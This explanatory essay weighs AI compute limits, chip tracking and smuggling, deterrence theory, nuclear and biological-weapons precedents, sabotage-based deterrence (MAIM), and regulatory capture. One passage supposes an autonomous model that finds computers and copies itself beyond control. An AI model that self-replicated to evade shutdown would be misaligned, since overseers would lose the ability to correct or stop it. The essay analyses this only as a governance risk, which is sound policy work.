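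Some improvements may help small projects very little. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains to a new kind of network, called the Transformer, and a better balance between model size and training data. In experiments that Ho describes, the Transformer's advantage over an older design grew with the size of the run, from 6 times the efficiency at 10^15 FLOP to 26 times at 3 × 10^16. But the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, a tiny fraction of a frontier run, so nobody knows whether the pattern continues at larger scales.

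A ceiling could also slow the research that undermines it. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, researchers needed large amounts of compute to develop and test the biggest past advances. If a treaty prohibited such experiments, algorithmic progress might fall below historical rates, and the ceiling would then work for longer. The calculations above leave this out, so they probably underestimate how long a ceiling would work if nearly everyone obeyed the treaty.

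### Training across many sites

Large companies already have a reason to spread training over several data centres, because it is difficult to get enough electricity in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a run using 10,000 MW might span a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. This would complicate inspections, but each site would still use about as much power as a city, so inspectors could find it.

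Training over the ordinary internet on many small clusters is a more serious problem for regulators. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that start-ups have pre-trained models with up to 10 billion weights this way, using computers on different continents. These models are small by frontier standards, and it is unclear whether the method can keep up with centralised training. If it does, inspectors will have to monitor much smaller facilities, as Scher and Thiergart warned.

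Cloud companies would face a similar problem, because none of them could see all of a run that used several providers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) concludes that such runs will be hard to detect unless the companies share information. Barnett suggests limiting how much memory an unmonitored cluster may have, lowering the size at which monitoring begins, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers. Each of these measures would bring more people and businesses under supervision.

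### When models think for longer

Developers can make a finished model more capable by letting it reason for longer before it answers, which a limit on training compute does not cover. If a model trained within the limit could become dangerous this way, regulators would have to monitor inference as well as training.

Barnett considers this threat more speculative than the one from ordinary gains in efficiency. If the extra reasoning needed a very large amount of compute, it would have to run in big data centres that inspectors were already monitoring. But the inspectors would have to tell a dangerous use apart from millions of ordinary requests, which is harder than finding one enormous training run.

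### Smuggled chips and the Megaspeed case

The United States tries to keep its most advanced chips out of China, so a rough form of chip tracking already exists, but it has worked poorly. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's compute and 3% of the world's. Even the low estimate is enough for 29 facilities, each with the capacity of 10,000 H100s.

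The estimate depends heavily on how much smuggling goes undetected. Public allegations, most of them unproven in court, add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's median assumption is that investigators detect a quarter of the smuggling, but it considers 10% to 80% plausible. Customs records also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

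Megaspeed, a data centre company based in Singapore, is the clearest example of what counting chips can reveal. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but when Nvidia catalogued the company's servers, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The other 50,000 or so were mostly newer models, with roughly the computing capacity of 111,000 H100s. At the speeds assumed earlier, they could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in under three days. The gap does not prove that the chips went to China, but by comparing imports with an inventory, investigators could see that there was a discrepancy to explain.

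The government acted much more slowly. Commerce Department agents investigated Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department in late 2025, according to a New York Times investigation that Lau and colleagues summarise. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. On 23 November 2026, the department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to them. That was about a year after the count, while a dangerous training run might take only weeks.

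Other measures that month were meant to close gaps in the system. The Commerce Department's rule of 16 November covered renting chips abroad, which a count of exports to China would miss. Nvidia announced that some foreign cloud companies would have to verify where its chips were. Leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip controls to the annual defence bill, and one proposal would permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them.

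Licences to export certain chips just below the frontier to China also require buyers to document who uses the chips, restrict resale and prevent unauthorised remote access, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). Regulators still need a way to confirm that the buyers are telling the truth.

Export controls are meant to keep chips away from one country, whereas a treaty would have to account for chips everywhere, including in American military facilities. China would have to declare the chips smuggled into the country. Smuggled chips often lack formal records, so even an honest Chinese government might struggle to prove it had found them all. Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban might also stockpile chips beforehand. Long public negotiations could therefore make the eventual count less complete.

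### When a dangerous model already exists

Compute limits lose much of their value once somebody has trained the model they were meant to prevent. Training it might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running a copy could take only a few. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

A developer that regretted training a dangerous model could not easily prove that it had deleted every copy. Training leaves copies on many chips and saves earlier versions. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, so rivals might still suspect a developer that had destroyed its model. He suggests monitoring the developer's inference and watching for attempts to copy the weights, though someone might have copied them before the monitoring began.

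If the weights were public, inspectors would have to look for small clusters worldwide. An autonomous model that could find computers and copy itself would be worse still. Barnett cites a RAND report on extreme countermeasures, such as shutting down the global internet, and notes that even these might fail. No existing model is known to pose a danger on that scale, but governments can't wait for proof of the danger if a limit is meant to stop anyone from training such a model.

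### Act early, or avoid a regime that will soon fail?

Barnett concludes that governments should act while they still can. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and nobody knows before training a new model what it will be able to do. Governments may therefore recognise a point of no return only after passing it. He wants them to locate existing chips, keep chipmaking concentrated, pay for better monitoring technology, require developers to report on their models' capabilities, and begin exchanging information with China, but he does not recommend a halt. He expects these steps to be relatively cheap, and they would let governments impose limits later if the danger became clearer.

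Sceptics think that limits on computing power would soon become either useless or unacceptably broad. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites Mueller's argument that AI compute is "just distributed computing", which governments could control only by controlling computer networks in general. He considers such control unrealistic at best. The paper treats his view as the strongest sceptical position and warns that large training runs could become undetectable within a decade if distributed training continues to improve. Efficiency gains might make small facilities dangerous much sooner. Regulators would then have to lower the ceiling, monitor smaller clusters and restrict more research, each of which would intrude on more people.

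A limit that works for only three years can still be worthwhile, but its value depends on what people do with the time. Supporters of such a limit therefore need to explain what they expect to have finished before it stops working.

How long a limit works also depends on which danger it is meant to prevent. A hidden facility with 1,000 chips has a hundredth of the compute of a declared one with 100,000, and better algorithms do not change that ratio if both sides have them. Letting declared developers use those algorithms does more to stop a secret project from gaining a decisive lead, but it would also make the declared models more powerful. Holding declared models at a fixed level of capability does more to stop well-known companies from building something dangerous, but it could let hidden projects catch up.

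Tracking would remain useful for longer against someone who wanted to replace a civil service or an army, because that would take large data centres. But running a model is also getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of test performance has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, and attributes about a threefold annual fall to better algorithms. If algorithms kept improving at that rate, work that now needs a million chips would need about 111,000 in two years and 12,000 in four. Even then, inspectors could usually find a facility with that many chips, provided the owner wasn't trying to hide it.

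The evidence supports starting to track chips now more strongly than it supports relying on a permanent ceiling on training compute. A record of new chips would be useful under a strict treaty, a loose one or ordinary export controls, and governments cannot easily reconstruct it later. A fixed ceiling could become ineffective within a few years, so any law or treaty that sets one needs a schedule for revising it.

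## Does regulation change what bad actors do?

Someone who plans to seize power with AI already intends to break more serious laws than a limit on training compute. Critics of precautionary regulation conclude that it would hold back only careful developers. Suppose ten equally capable developers are each trying to build a controllable superintelligence, and one of them would use it to take over the country. He has a 10% chance of finishing first if all ten continue, but he is certain to finish first if a law stops the other nine and he ignores it.

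People who fear concentrated power can't easily dismiss this objection, because the more power superintelligence would bring, the worse it would be to leave it to the one developer who breaks the law. But the example assumes that the law has no effect on him. The law may not change what he wants, but he also needs chips, staff and time, and he has to finish the project without anyone stopping him.

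### Motive, means and payoff

A bad actor's motive is what he wants, and his means are what he needs to get it, such as chips, model weights and skilled staff. His expected payoff is what he stands to gain on average from trying, allowing for the chance that he fails or gets caught. Laws against bank robbery have probably changed few people's desire for money, but a vault limits a robber's means, and the police lower his expected payoff.

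Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make a similar distinction in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They propose deterrence to change what rival states intend to do, and nonproliferation (stopping dangerous technology from spreading) to limit what terrorists can do. A state may still want to dominate the world after giving up any intention of doing so.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an actor has a 20% chance of winning a prize worth 100 to him, and trying costs 10. The expected value is 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10, so he goes ahead. The government then introduces inspections that have a 30% chance of catching him before he finishes. If caught, he loses the prize and faces a penalty worth 50. His chance of success falls to 0.2 × 0.7 = 14%, and the expected value falls to 0.14 × 100 − 10 − 0.3 × 50 = −11, so trying is no longer worthwhile even though he wants the prize as much as before.

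Someone who values the prize at 1,000 would still try, because the expected value of trying falls only from 190 to 115. But his chance of success drops from 20% to 14%, because inspectors might stop him.

| Value of the prize | Expected value without inspections | Expected value with inspections | Chance of detection needed to deter him |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | −11 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 190 | 115 | 76% |
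| 10,000 | 1,990 | 1,375 | 97% |

Harsher penalties could make up for weak inspections, but only to a point. If the chance of detection stayed at 30%, the penalty would have to exceed 433 to deter someone who values the prize at 1,000, and about 4,600 if he values it at 10,000. There may be no penalty that large, because a person can lose no more than his life and his fortune.

These figures also assume that the law doesn't help him by removing his competitors, which critics expect it to do. If the law raised his chance of winning from 20% to 30% before accounting for inspections, he would succeed 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% of the time, slightly more often than with no law. In the example of ten developers, his chance jumps from 10% to 100%, so inspectors would need more than a 90% chance of stopping him for the law to make anyone safer. They might manage that against an undisguised project with 100,000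 chips but probably not against one with 1,000, though a project that small would hardly be an equal competitor.

### Who could get a dangerous model?

Whether a rule can influence someone depends partly on how they would obtain a dangerous model. The table covers five kinds of actor, including racers, who build mainly because they fear a rival will do so first.

| Actor | Could it build one? | Could it steal one? | Could it download one, if published? | What a rule could change |
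|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit-seeking firm | A few could | Some could, but they have much to lose | Yes | Whether breaking the rule is profitable |
| Racer | Leading developers and major powers could | Major powers could | Yes | Whether it has to fear its rivals |
| Hostile state | Only with a great many chips | Often | Yes | Its access to chips and weights, and what other states would do to it |
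| Small malicious group | No | Probably only with inside help | Yes | Whether there is anything to download |
| Insider at a licensed developer | Yes, with the employer's chips | Yes | Yes | Whether colleagues or auditors would notice |

Most developers able to train frontier models are seeking profit or racing competitors. They aren't bad actors in the sense used here, because they don't set out to seize power or cause mass harm, but their decisions largely determine which models a bad actor could steal or download. Regulation can therefore protect people from bad actors even if only law-abiding companies follow it.

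Regulation can hinder bad actors who would never obey it, and a terrorist group is the clearest case. It can't assemble the tens of thousands of chips needed to train a frontier model, and the threat of prison means little to members who expect to die. Its best chance of getting a dangerous model is for a respectable company to publish the weights, so a law against publishing such weights would work by constraining companies.

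But the law has to take effect before the weights are public. After that, as Barnett warns, governments would have little hope of keeping people from running the model on their own chips. If a developer had shared the weights with only a limited group, the authorities might still stop the weights from spreading.

Hostile states without enough chips to train a frontier model could send hackers or spies to steal one. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) says that security at most AI laboratories is remarkably lax and that well-resourced nations can get at their information. A rule requiring developers to protect their model weights would bind only the developers, but it would make theft harder for every foreign thief.

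Insiders are harder to stop because their employer has given them access. Requiring a licence to train a powerful model doesn't prevent an executive from secretly training it to be loyal to him. Regulators could require two people to approve any change to the training process, and independent auditors to keep the records. An executive could still recruit an accomplice, but each person who learns of the plan might report it.

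### Certainty and severity of punishment

The criminologist Nagin concludes in *Deterrence* that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. He reviews five studies of imprisonment that he finds convincing. In Richmond, Virginia, prosecutors took gun crimes by people with felony records to federal court, where sentences were far longer, but this had no apparent deterrent effect. In Florida, young offenders face much harsher adult courts from the age of 18, but their offending hardly fell when they reached that age.

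Longer sentences deterred some people in California, where a third serious felony could mean 25 years or more in prison. People with two such convictions had arrest rates about 20% lower than similar people with only one. But the extra imprisonment probably cost far more than preventing those crimes was worth.

By contrast, the threat of a short jail stay worked well when it was nearly certain to be carried out. In a randomised trial, people with overdue court fines were much more willing to pay when they faced imminent imprisonment. Nagin points out that certainty alone would not have been enough, because the consequence also had to be unpleasant.

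He suggests that certainty matters more partly because people who are arrested can lose their friends' respect, their jobs and their standing, whatever the sentence. In the earlier example, certainty also matters more because an actor whom inspectors catch in time loses the prize as well as facing the penalty. For the actor who values the prize at 1,000, doubling the penalty reduces his expected value from 115 to 100, while doubling the chance of detection reduces it to 40.

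On this evidence, Congress would gain more from paying for extra inspectors than from raising the maximum sentence in the Sanders and Casar bill from 20 years to 30. However, the evidence comes from burglars, debtors and people who commit gun crimes. Someone who expects to control the courts after seizing power may not care about any prison sentence. An engineer asked to help probably would, and might also fear losing their career if the plan came out.

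Inspections can deter people only if those people believe they would be caught. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, identifies the perceived certainty of punishment as the most important factor. A government that kept its best detection methods secret might catch more violators but deter fewer. Tyler also reports that researchers consider deterrence an expensive way to achieve small gains in compliance, and that other approaches can do at least as well for less.

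Research on corporate crime supports using several methods together. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined the results of 58 studies. Laws alone and punishments alone had no significant effect on companies. Regulatory policies such as inspections had a significant effect in some kinds of study but not others, while combinations of methods consistently deterred both companies and individuals. The paper recommends regular inspections that include help or education for the industry. For AI, that might mean giving technical help to a developer that reports a failed safety test, and reserving prosecution for one that hides it.

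### Why so few states have nuclear weapons

No police force can arrest a state, so evidence about crime says little about what governments would do. The history of nuclear weapons is more relevant. In 1963, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have them by the 1970s, but only nine do today. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counts 31 countries that at least explored a weapons programme, of which ten acquired usable weapons. (Published summaries of his study disagree on whether 16 or 17 went as far as launching a programme.)

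Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear security, argues in Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* that most states decided the bomb was not worth building. The superpowers offered allies protection if they gave up their nuclear ambitions, which reduced the benefit of having a bomb. Export controls made building one slower and more expensive, and the threat of sanctions or military attack made it riskier. A norm against acquiring nuclear weapons also developed over time, which may have weakened many governments' desire for them.

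Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons left on its soil when the Soviet Union broke up, even though it feared what Russia might do once they were gone. Keeping them would have made the new country a pariah and put badly needed economic aid at risk, according to HCSS (2025), a research centre in The Hague. Ukraine sought binding American security guarantees, but the United States refused to give them. Russia invaded in 2014 and again, on a much larger scale, in 2022. Other governments may therefore want more than promises before they give up a source of military power.

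Sanctions have a mixed reputation because their failures are more visible than their successes. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) examines a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, along with the nuclear programmes of South Korea and Taiwan. It finds that since the late 1970s, sanctions have deterred states from starting nuclear programmes but have not halted those already under way. States that depended heavily on the United States had the most to lose, and most of them never started a programme. The few states that did were inward-looking regimes on which sanctions had little effect, so counting only the sanctions that were imposed underestimates the effect of the threat.

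If AI follows the same pattern, governments should announce penalties before a rival has invested in a forbidden project. A study summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative is consistent with this. It found that the nonproliferation regime discouraged states from starting nuclear programmes but made states with existing programmes less likely to give them up. That is discouraging for a rule about frontier AI, because the United States and China are already far along in developing it.

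A country would also give up more by forgoing advanced AI than by forgoing the bomb. A state without nuclear weapons can still have nuclear power stations and a rich economy, while a limit on AI might restrict products that companies want to sell. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) warns that the nuclear comparison inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. Robichaud draws lessons from the comparison but admits that it can quickly break down. He also thinks a careful, patient cheater is likely to get the bomb eventually.

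### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union's violation of the Biological Weapons Convention is better evidence for the critics. In November 1969, the United States announced it was ending its offensive biological weapons programme, and it had destroyed its stockpiles by 1972. Britain's draft of a treaty banning such weapons included on-site inspections and a ban on research, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both.

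At the end of 1971, a few months before the Biological Weapons Convention was ready to sign, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) reports that the programme grew to 40 to 50 facilities, some of which could have started making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of being ordered to. The programme violated the treaty from the day it took effect in 1975. Western governments had little good intelligence about the programme until October 1989, when the director of a major Soviet laboratory defected to Britain.

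Even then, the programme continued. American and British leaders and officials pressed Moscow to end it as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, knew about the programme but repeatedly denied that it existed. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, promised to abolish it and dismiss the officials responsible, but did neither. Talks about access to Russia's military laboratories collapsed in 1996, and three of them were still closed to outsiders in 2014. Western governments had more success at the programme's civilian sites, where they gained access by paying to convert the facilities to peaceful work.

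The treaty failed to restrain the Soviet Union, the state that most needed restraint. But it did not disarm the United States, which had already chosen to stop. It also didn't test verified limits, because it provided for no inspections. Soviet leaders faced a small chance of detection and no penalty they feared. Supporters of an AI treaty should worry more about the years after 1989, when other governments knew about the violation and still couldn't end it, because inspections also need governments that are prepared to act on the findings.

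Inspections might also have reassured the Soviet Union. In the late 1960s, the FBI and the US Army began feeding Soviet intelligence false information about American biological weapons. Even after the 1969 announcement, a double agent told Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its programme. According to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas wrote in their 2012 history that this may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped, which gave the Soviet programme impetus. But in his 2014 testimony, Leitenberg described interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. The Soviet leaders' reasons remain unclear, so we can't tell whether they were racing because they feared American cheating or would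 have cheated anyway.

### When rivals race out of fear

That difference matters because a verified limit can remove a competitor's reason to race. The economist Kaushik Basu, writing in Mint, describes the competition between AI companies, and between the United States and China, as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had held back.

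Other rivals may be in an assurance game, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too. A government might see the race this way if it believes nobody could control superintelligence, because winning would then be a disaster for the winner too. The invented numbers below show how much one side values each outcome.

| What this side does | What the rival does | Value in a prisoner's dilemma | Value in an assurance game |
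|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 3 | 4 |
| Races | Holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Races | Races | 1 | 1 |
| Holds back | Races | 0 | 0 |

In the assurance game, a side races only because it mistrusts its rival. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better when *p* is above 50%. A side that is only 40% sure of its rival will race, even though it would prefer that neither did. If inspections raise its confidence to 60%, it will hold back without being fined or changing what it wants.

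A prisoner's dilemma is more difficult, because each side is tempted to cheat even on a rival it trusts. But inspections can still help if each side agrees to hold back only while the other does. A cheater then gets 4 if inspectors miss the violation, but only 1 if they discover it in time for the rival to start racing again. If the chance of timely discovery is *d*, cheating yields 4 − 3*d* on average, which is less than the 3 from keeping the agreement when *d* is above one third. Timely discovery is hard, since a forbidden training run could take less than a month and a dangerous model is easy to copy afterwards.

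Barnett expects states to accept long-term limits only if they are confident their rivals are complying. He cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union allowed invasive monitoring of their nuclear sites despite deep mutual distrust. Latin American countries gave each other a similar assurance by promising to keep their region free of nuclear weapons. Robichaud thinks such promises helped countries avoid costly arms races, because each could credibly show its neighbours that it was not seeking a bomb.

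The more rivals a country has, the harder it is to be sure that all of them will hold back. If a country is 90% sure that each rival will hold back, and the rivals decide independently, it can be 81% sure that two rivals both will, but only 35% sure that ten all will. This is one reason Barnett worries about advanced AI development spreading beyond the United States and China.

A law can reassure companies about their competitors more easily within one country, because it binds all of them at once. Anthropic's revised policy, under which it would not pause without a significant lead, suggests that at least one developer's restraint depends on what its competitors do. Such a company might willingly comply with a rule it would not adopt alone, although the rule would reassure it less about foreign developers.

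An offer of mutual inspections may also help reveal who is racing out of fear. A frightened rival has a reason to accept, while one that wants to dominate has a reason to refuse or cheat. But a refusal would not prove bad intentions, because a government might simply want to protect its military secrets.

Basu thinks the United States should seek a global agreement and has no reason to race at full speed even if it fails to get one. He points out that the only country to use nuclear weapons in war did so while it had a monopoly on them. In his view, nuclear restraint began only after other countries had the bomb, which is an argument against trying to win an AI monopoly regardless of the consequences.

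### Export controls and self-sufficiency

Export controls limit what a rival can do without offering it any assurance in return, so they can give it more reason to produce its own supply. Suppose a country could build a domestic chip industry at a cost of 100, and losing access to foreign chips would cost it 500. If it thinks there is a 10% chance of being cut off, its expected loss is 50, so it keeps importing. If a foreign government then restricts some sales, the country may raise its estimate to 60%. Its expected loss is now 300, so the industry is worth building.

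That would also weaken later threats. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* implies that countries fear sanctions more when they depend more on whoever imposes them. A country that makes its own chips has less to fear from a foreign supplier. Inspectors who rely on counting chips at a few factories would also have new factories to monitor, perhaps in a country that refuses to let them in.

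The effect of export controls on China is difficult to measure. Its government was subsidising chipmakers long before the United States restricted sales of AI chips in 2022, so the controls cannot be the only reason for its efforts, but they may have made those efforts more urgent.

Controls on chips and controls on chipmaking equipment may both make a country want to be self-sufficient, but equipment controls make self-sufficiency much harder to achieve. Barnett favours restricting this equipment, at least in places unlikely to accept inspections later, because that would keep chip production concentrated. Selling a rival slightly older chips might reduce its incentive to build factories, but the rival would gain computing power in the meantime. An agreement that offered chips in exchange for inspections would reduce this trade-off, since the rival would lose its supply if it cheated.

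### Deterrence by sabotage

States that can't agree on inspections could threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If any state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would disable the project before it succeeded. They might start with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort.

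The argument is that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate its rivals. Those rivals could not rely on its promise to use that power peacefully, so they would have a strong reason to stop it first. They would also be able to stop it, because frontier AI depends on fragile supply chains and on huge data centres that are hard to hide or put underground. A sensible government would expect this and not try to gain sole control.

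MAIM would work through prevention, whereas nuclear deterrence works by threatening retaliation after an attack. MAIM would therefore not require the victim to know who had sabotaged its project. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this kind of prevention to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. They want states to discuss in advance what would provoke them and to agree on a series of escalating responses. Their main example of a provocation is a large fleet of AI systems that designs its own successors without human involvement.

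Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND doubt that such a threat would deter anyone. In Hendrycks and Khoja's account, their critique is that a state that gives up its project loses the same thing as a state whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well try. The earlier example, in which an actor has a 20% chance of a prize worth 100, shows when this is right. If sabotage destroys his project but does him no other harm, then with a 30% chance of sabotage, trying is still worth 0.14 × 100 − 10 = 4. Trying has a negative expected value only when the chance of sabotage exceeds 50%.

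Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful even if the rival goes ahead. It would slow the project down, make the rival spend money on defences, and push it towards less provocative methods. If the rival fortified its data centres and refused all talks, others would have a clearer idea of its intentions. This is a weaker claim than saying that MAIM would prevent anyone from building superintelligence.

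Other critics doubt that states would know when to strike. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* says that rivals would need to recognise some level of AI progress and stop it before anyone built smarter-than-human AI. David Abecassis argues that self-improving AI systems might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for anyone to react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most forecasts put this at months or years, and that states could choose an earlier trigger if necessary. They also think a threat can work without an exact trigger. For example, American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems willing to test how destructive it would have to be.

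Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI deterrence is unlike nuclear deterrence. They also question whether either superpower could gain a decisive advantage, since the United States and China are probably only months apart, according to Hendrycks and Khoja. If Wildeford and Delaney are right, states have less reason to risk a war over each other's data centres. But Hendrycks and Khoja think a country that fully automated its AI research could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one.

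*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) explains that MAIM also requires AI projects to be secure enough to keep their models from terrorists, but open enough for rival states to watch and sabotage them. A rule requiring laboratories to protect their weights better would therefore help against thieves but could undermine MAIM. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, states could threaten only missile attacks, which would be dangerously unstable.

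Leaders might not be willing to carry out such threats. Barnett thinks that those alarmed enough to restrain their own AI developers would probably be willing to enforce limits on others. A government racing to develop AI itself would have less credibility, because its rivals could reasonably suspect it of sabotaging a competitor rather than preventing a catastrophe.

Hendrycks and Khoja present MAIM partly as a route to a treaty with inspections. States are unlikely to accept a voluntary halt unless they can detect and stop violations, and the ability to sabotage a project gives them some means of enforcement. But a government that misjudged its rival's progress could start a war by using that ability. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this danger but argue that it comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. If so, inspections would reduce it in a way that threats alone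 cannot, by giving governments better evidence of a rival's progress before they decide whether to attack.

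## Would regulation itself concentrate power?

A government that could stop every company from building superintelligence could also decide to build it alone. People who support precaution because they fear concentrated power therefore have to worry about the regulator as well as the developers.

Regulation could favour big companies, either because small ones can't afford to comply or because the industry gains control of its regulator. It could also favour governments, by letting them decide who may use large amounts of computing power or by merging all AI development into one project.

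### Compliance costs

Much of the cost of complying with regulation is fixed. A developer needs similar lawyers, safety tests and paperwork whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. If these cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in annual revenue spends 0.1% of its revenue on them, while a company with $40 million in revenue spends half. The smaller company may give up or sell itself to the larger one.

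There is little direct evidence that regulating AI concentrates power, because few binding rules have been in force for long. Chen (2026), in *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears*, argues that the largest laboratories can absorb compliance costs more easily than smaller competitors. He also reports that 26 state attorneys general from both parties asked Congress for safety and transparency rules that would not shield the leading companies from competition.

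Legislators can reduce the burden by exempting small firms. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties, including yearly outside audits starting in 2028, fall only on developers whose revenue, counting affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Smaller frontier developers mainly have to publish basic facts about new models and report serious safety incidents. Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments, says the maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest developer that needs an audit, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Rules this light are unlikely to ruin a competitor, but they may not deter a rich company from breaking them.

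Under the revenue test, a new laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no sales would not need an audit, however capable its models were. Licensing is harder on newcomers than disclosure is, because it makes them wait for permission while established firms keep selling.

An industry can also become concentrated without regulation. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that after a bust like the one in railroads, dominant firms could absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Five companies had acquired 71% of the world's AI compute by the end of 2025, when little safety regulation was in force. Obeying a safety law also costs little compared with a frontier training run, so the expense probably matters more to firms that adapt existing models than to would-be rivals of OpenAI.

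### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains so much influence over its regulator that the regulator serves the industry instead of the public. AI regulators are especially vulnerable because many of the people who understand frontier models work for the developers, used to work for them or hope to.

On 30 November 2026, Amodei published a second essay on pacing frontier AI development, proposing principles for legislation. He wants developers to assess a new frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the model, and the government could stop the developer from going ahead. He also wants a limit on how fast AI can improve AI. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an article on the conservative opinion site HotAir, alleges that the outside testers would come from a movement that shares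 funders and personal ties with Anthropic, which would give the company's allies control over its rivals.

The article is partisan, and shared funders do not prove that a tester would falsify a result. But a tester whose report could lead the government to stop a competitor's model would have power, and the public should not have to take its independence on trust. SB 315 prohibits the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, apart from the audit fee, which can't depend on the result. The audit report must also list any conflicts of interest. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. A regulator could assign auditors instead.

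Companies can also use their influence to weaken rules. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters and AI* cites an investigation by two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which found that industry pressure had weakened the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In California, OpenAI and other companies lobbied against a 2024 safety bill, which failed. This opposition counts against the theory that safety rules are mainly a way for large companies to crush small ones, because large companies would then have welcomed the rules. Still, a company might fight a strict rule and support a milder one that hurts its rivals more.

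Under the White House accord, the industry largely regulates itself. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, points out that the accord leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the right to receive reports or punish violations. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, prefer a new public agency that would require safety tests, promote competition and protect personal data. Such an agency would have a reason to object if a safety rule mainly protected the market leaders.

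Narayanan and Kapoor favor having several regulators, ideally competing ones. Capturing five agencies is harder than capturing one, but developers might look for the most lenient.

### Control over who may compute

The American government can already restrict AI companies without a law written for that purpose. In June 2026, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, citing national security. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. The legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman call this "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute.

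A president who can suspend a company's main product and restore it after private talks could demand something in return, such as a model that obeys him. The episode isn't evidence that anyone abused this power, but a law with published criteria and a right of appeal would make abuse harder. In this respect, new legislation might leave the president with less power than he has now.

A treaty or law that limits training would give the state more control, and how much more depends on the smallest facility that inspectors have to find. If only sites with 100,000 chips matter, inspectors can visit a modest number of enormous buildings that are visible from space. If sites with 100 chips matter, inspectors have to cover 10,000 to 30,000 ordinary data centres of at least that size. Only 335 to 1,325 data centres are large enough to hold 10,000 chips. If each inspector makes 20 visits a year, 17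 to 66 inspectors could cover these larger sites, but covering all the sites would take 500 to 1,500.

The search also becomes more intrusive. A container of chips could be in any factory, warehouse or office, so inspectors would want electricity records, sales records and the right to enter private buildings on weak evidence. An agency with those powers could use them to find an opposition newspaper's servers. Developers keep learning to train models with less compute, so regulators would have to search ever smaller places to maintain the same protection. Narayanan and Kapoor predict "increasingly draconian measures" in *AI as Normal Technology*, their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

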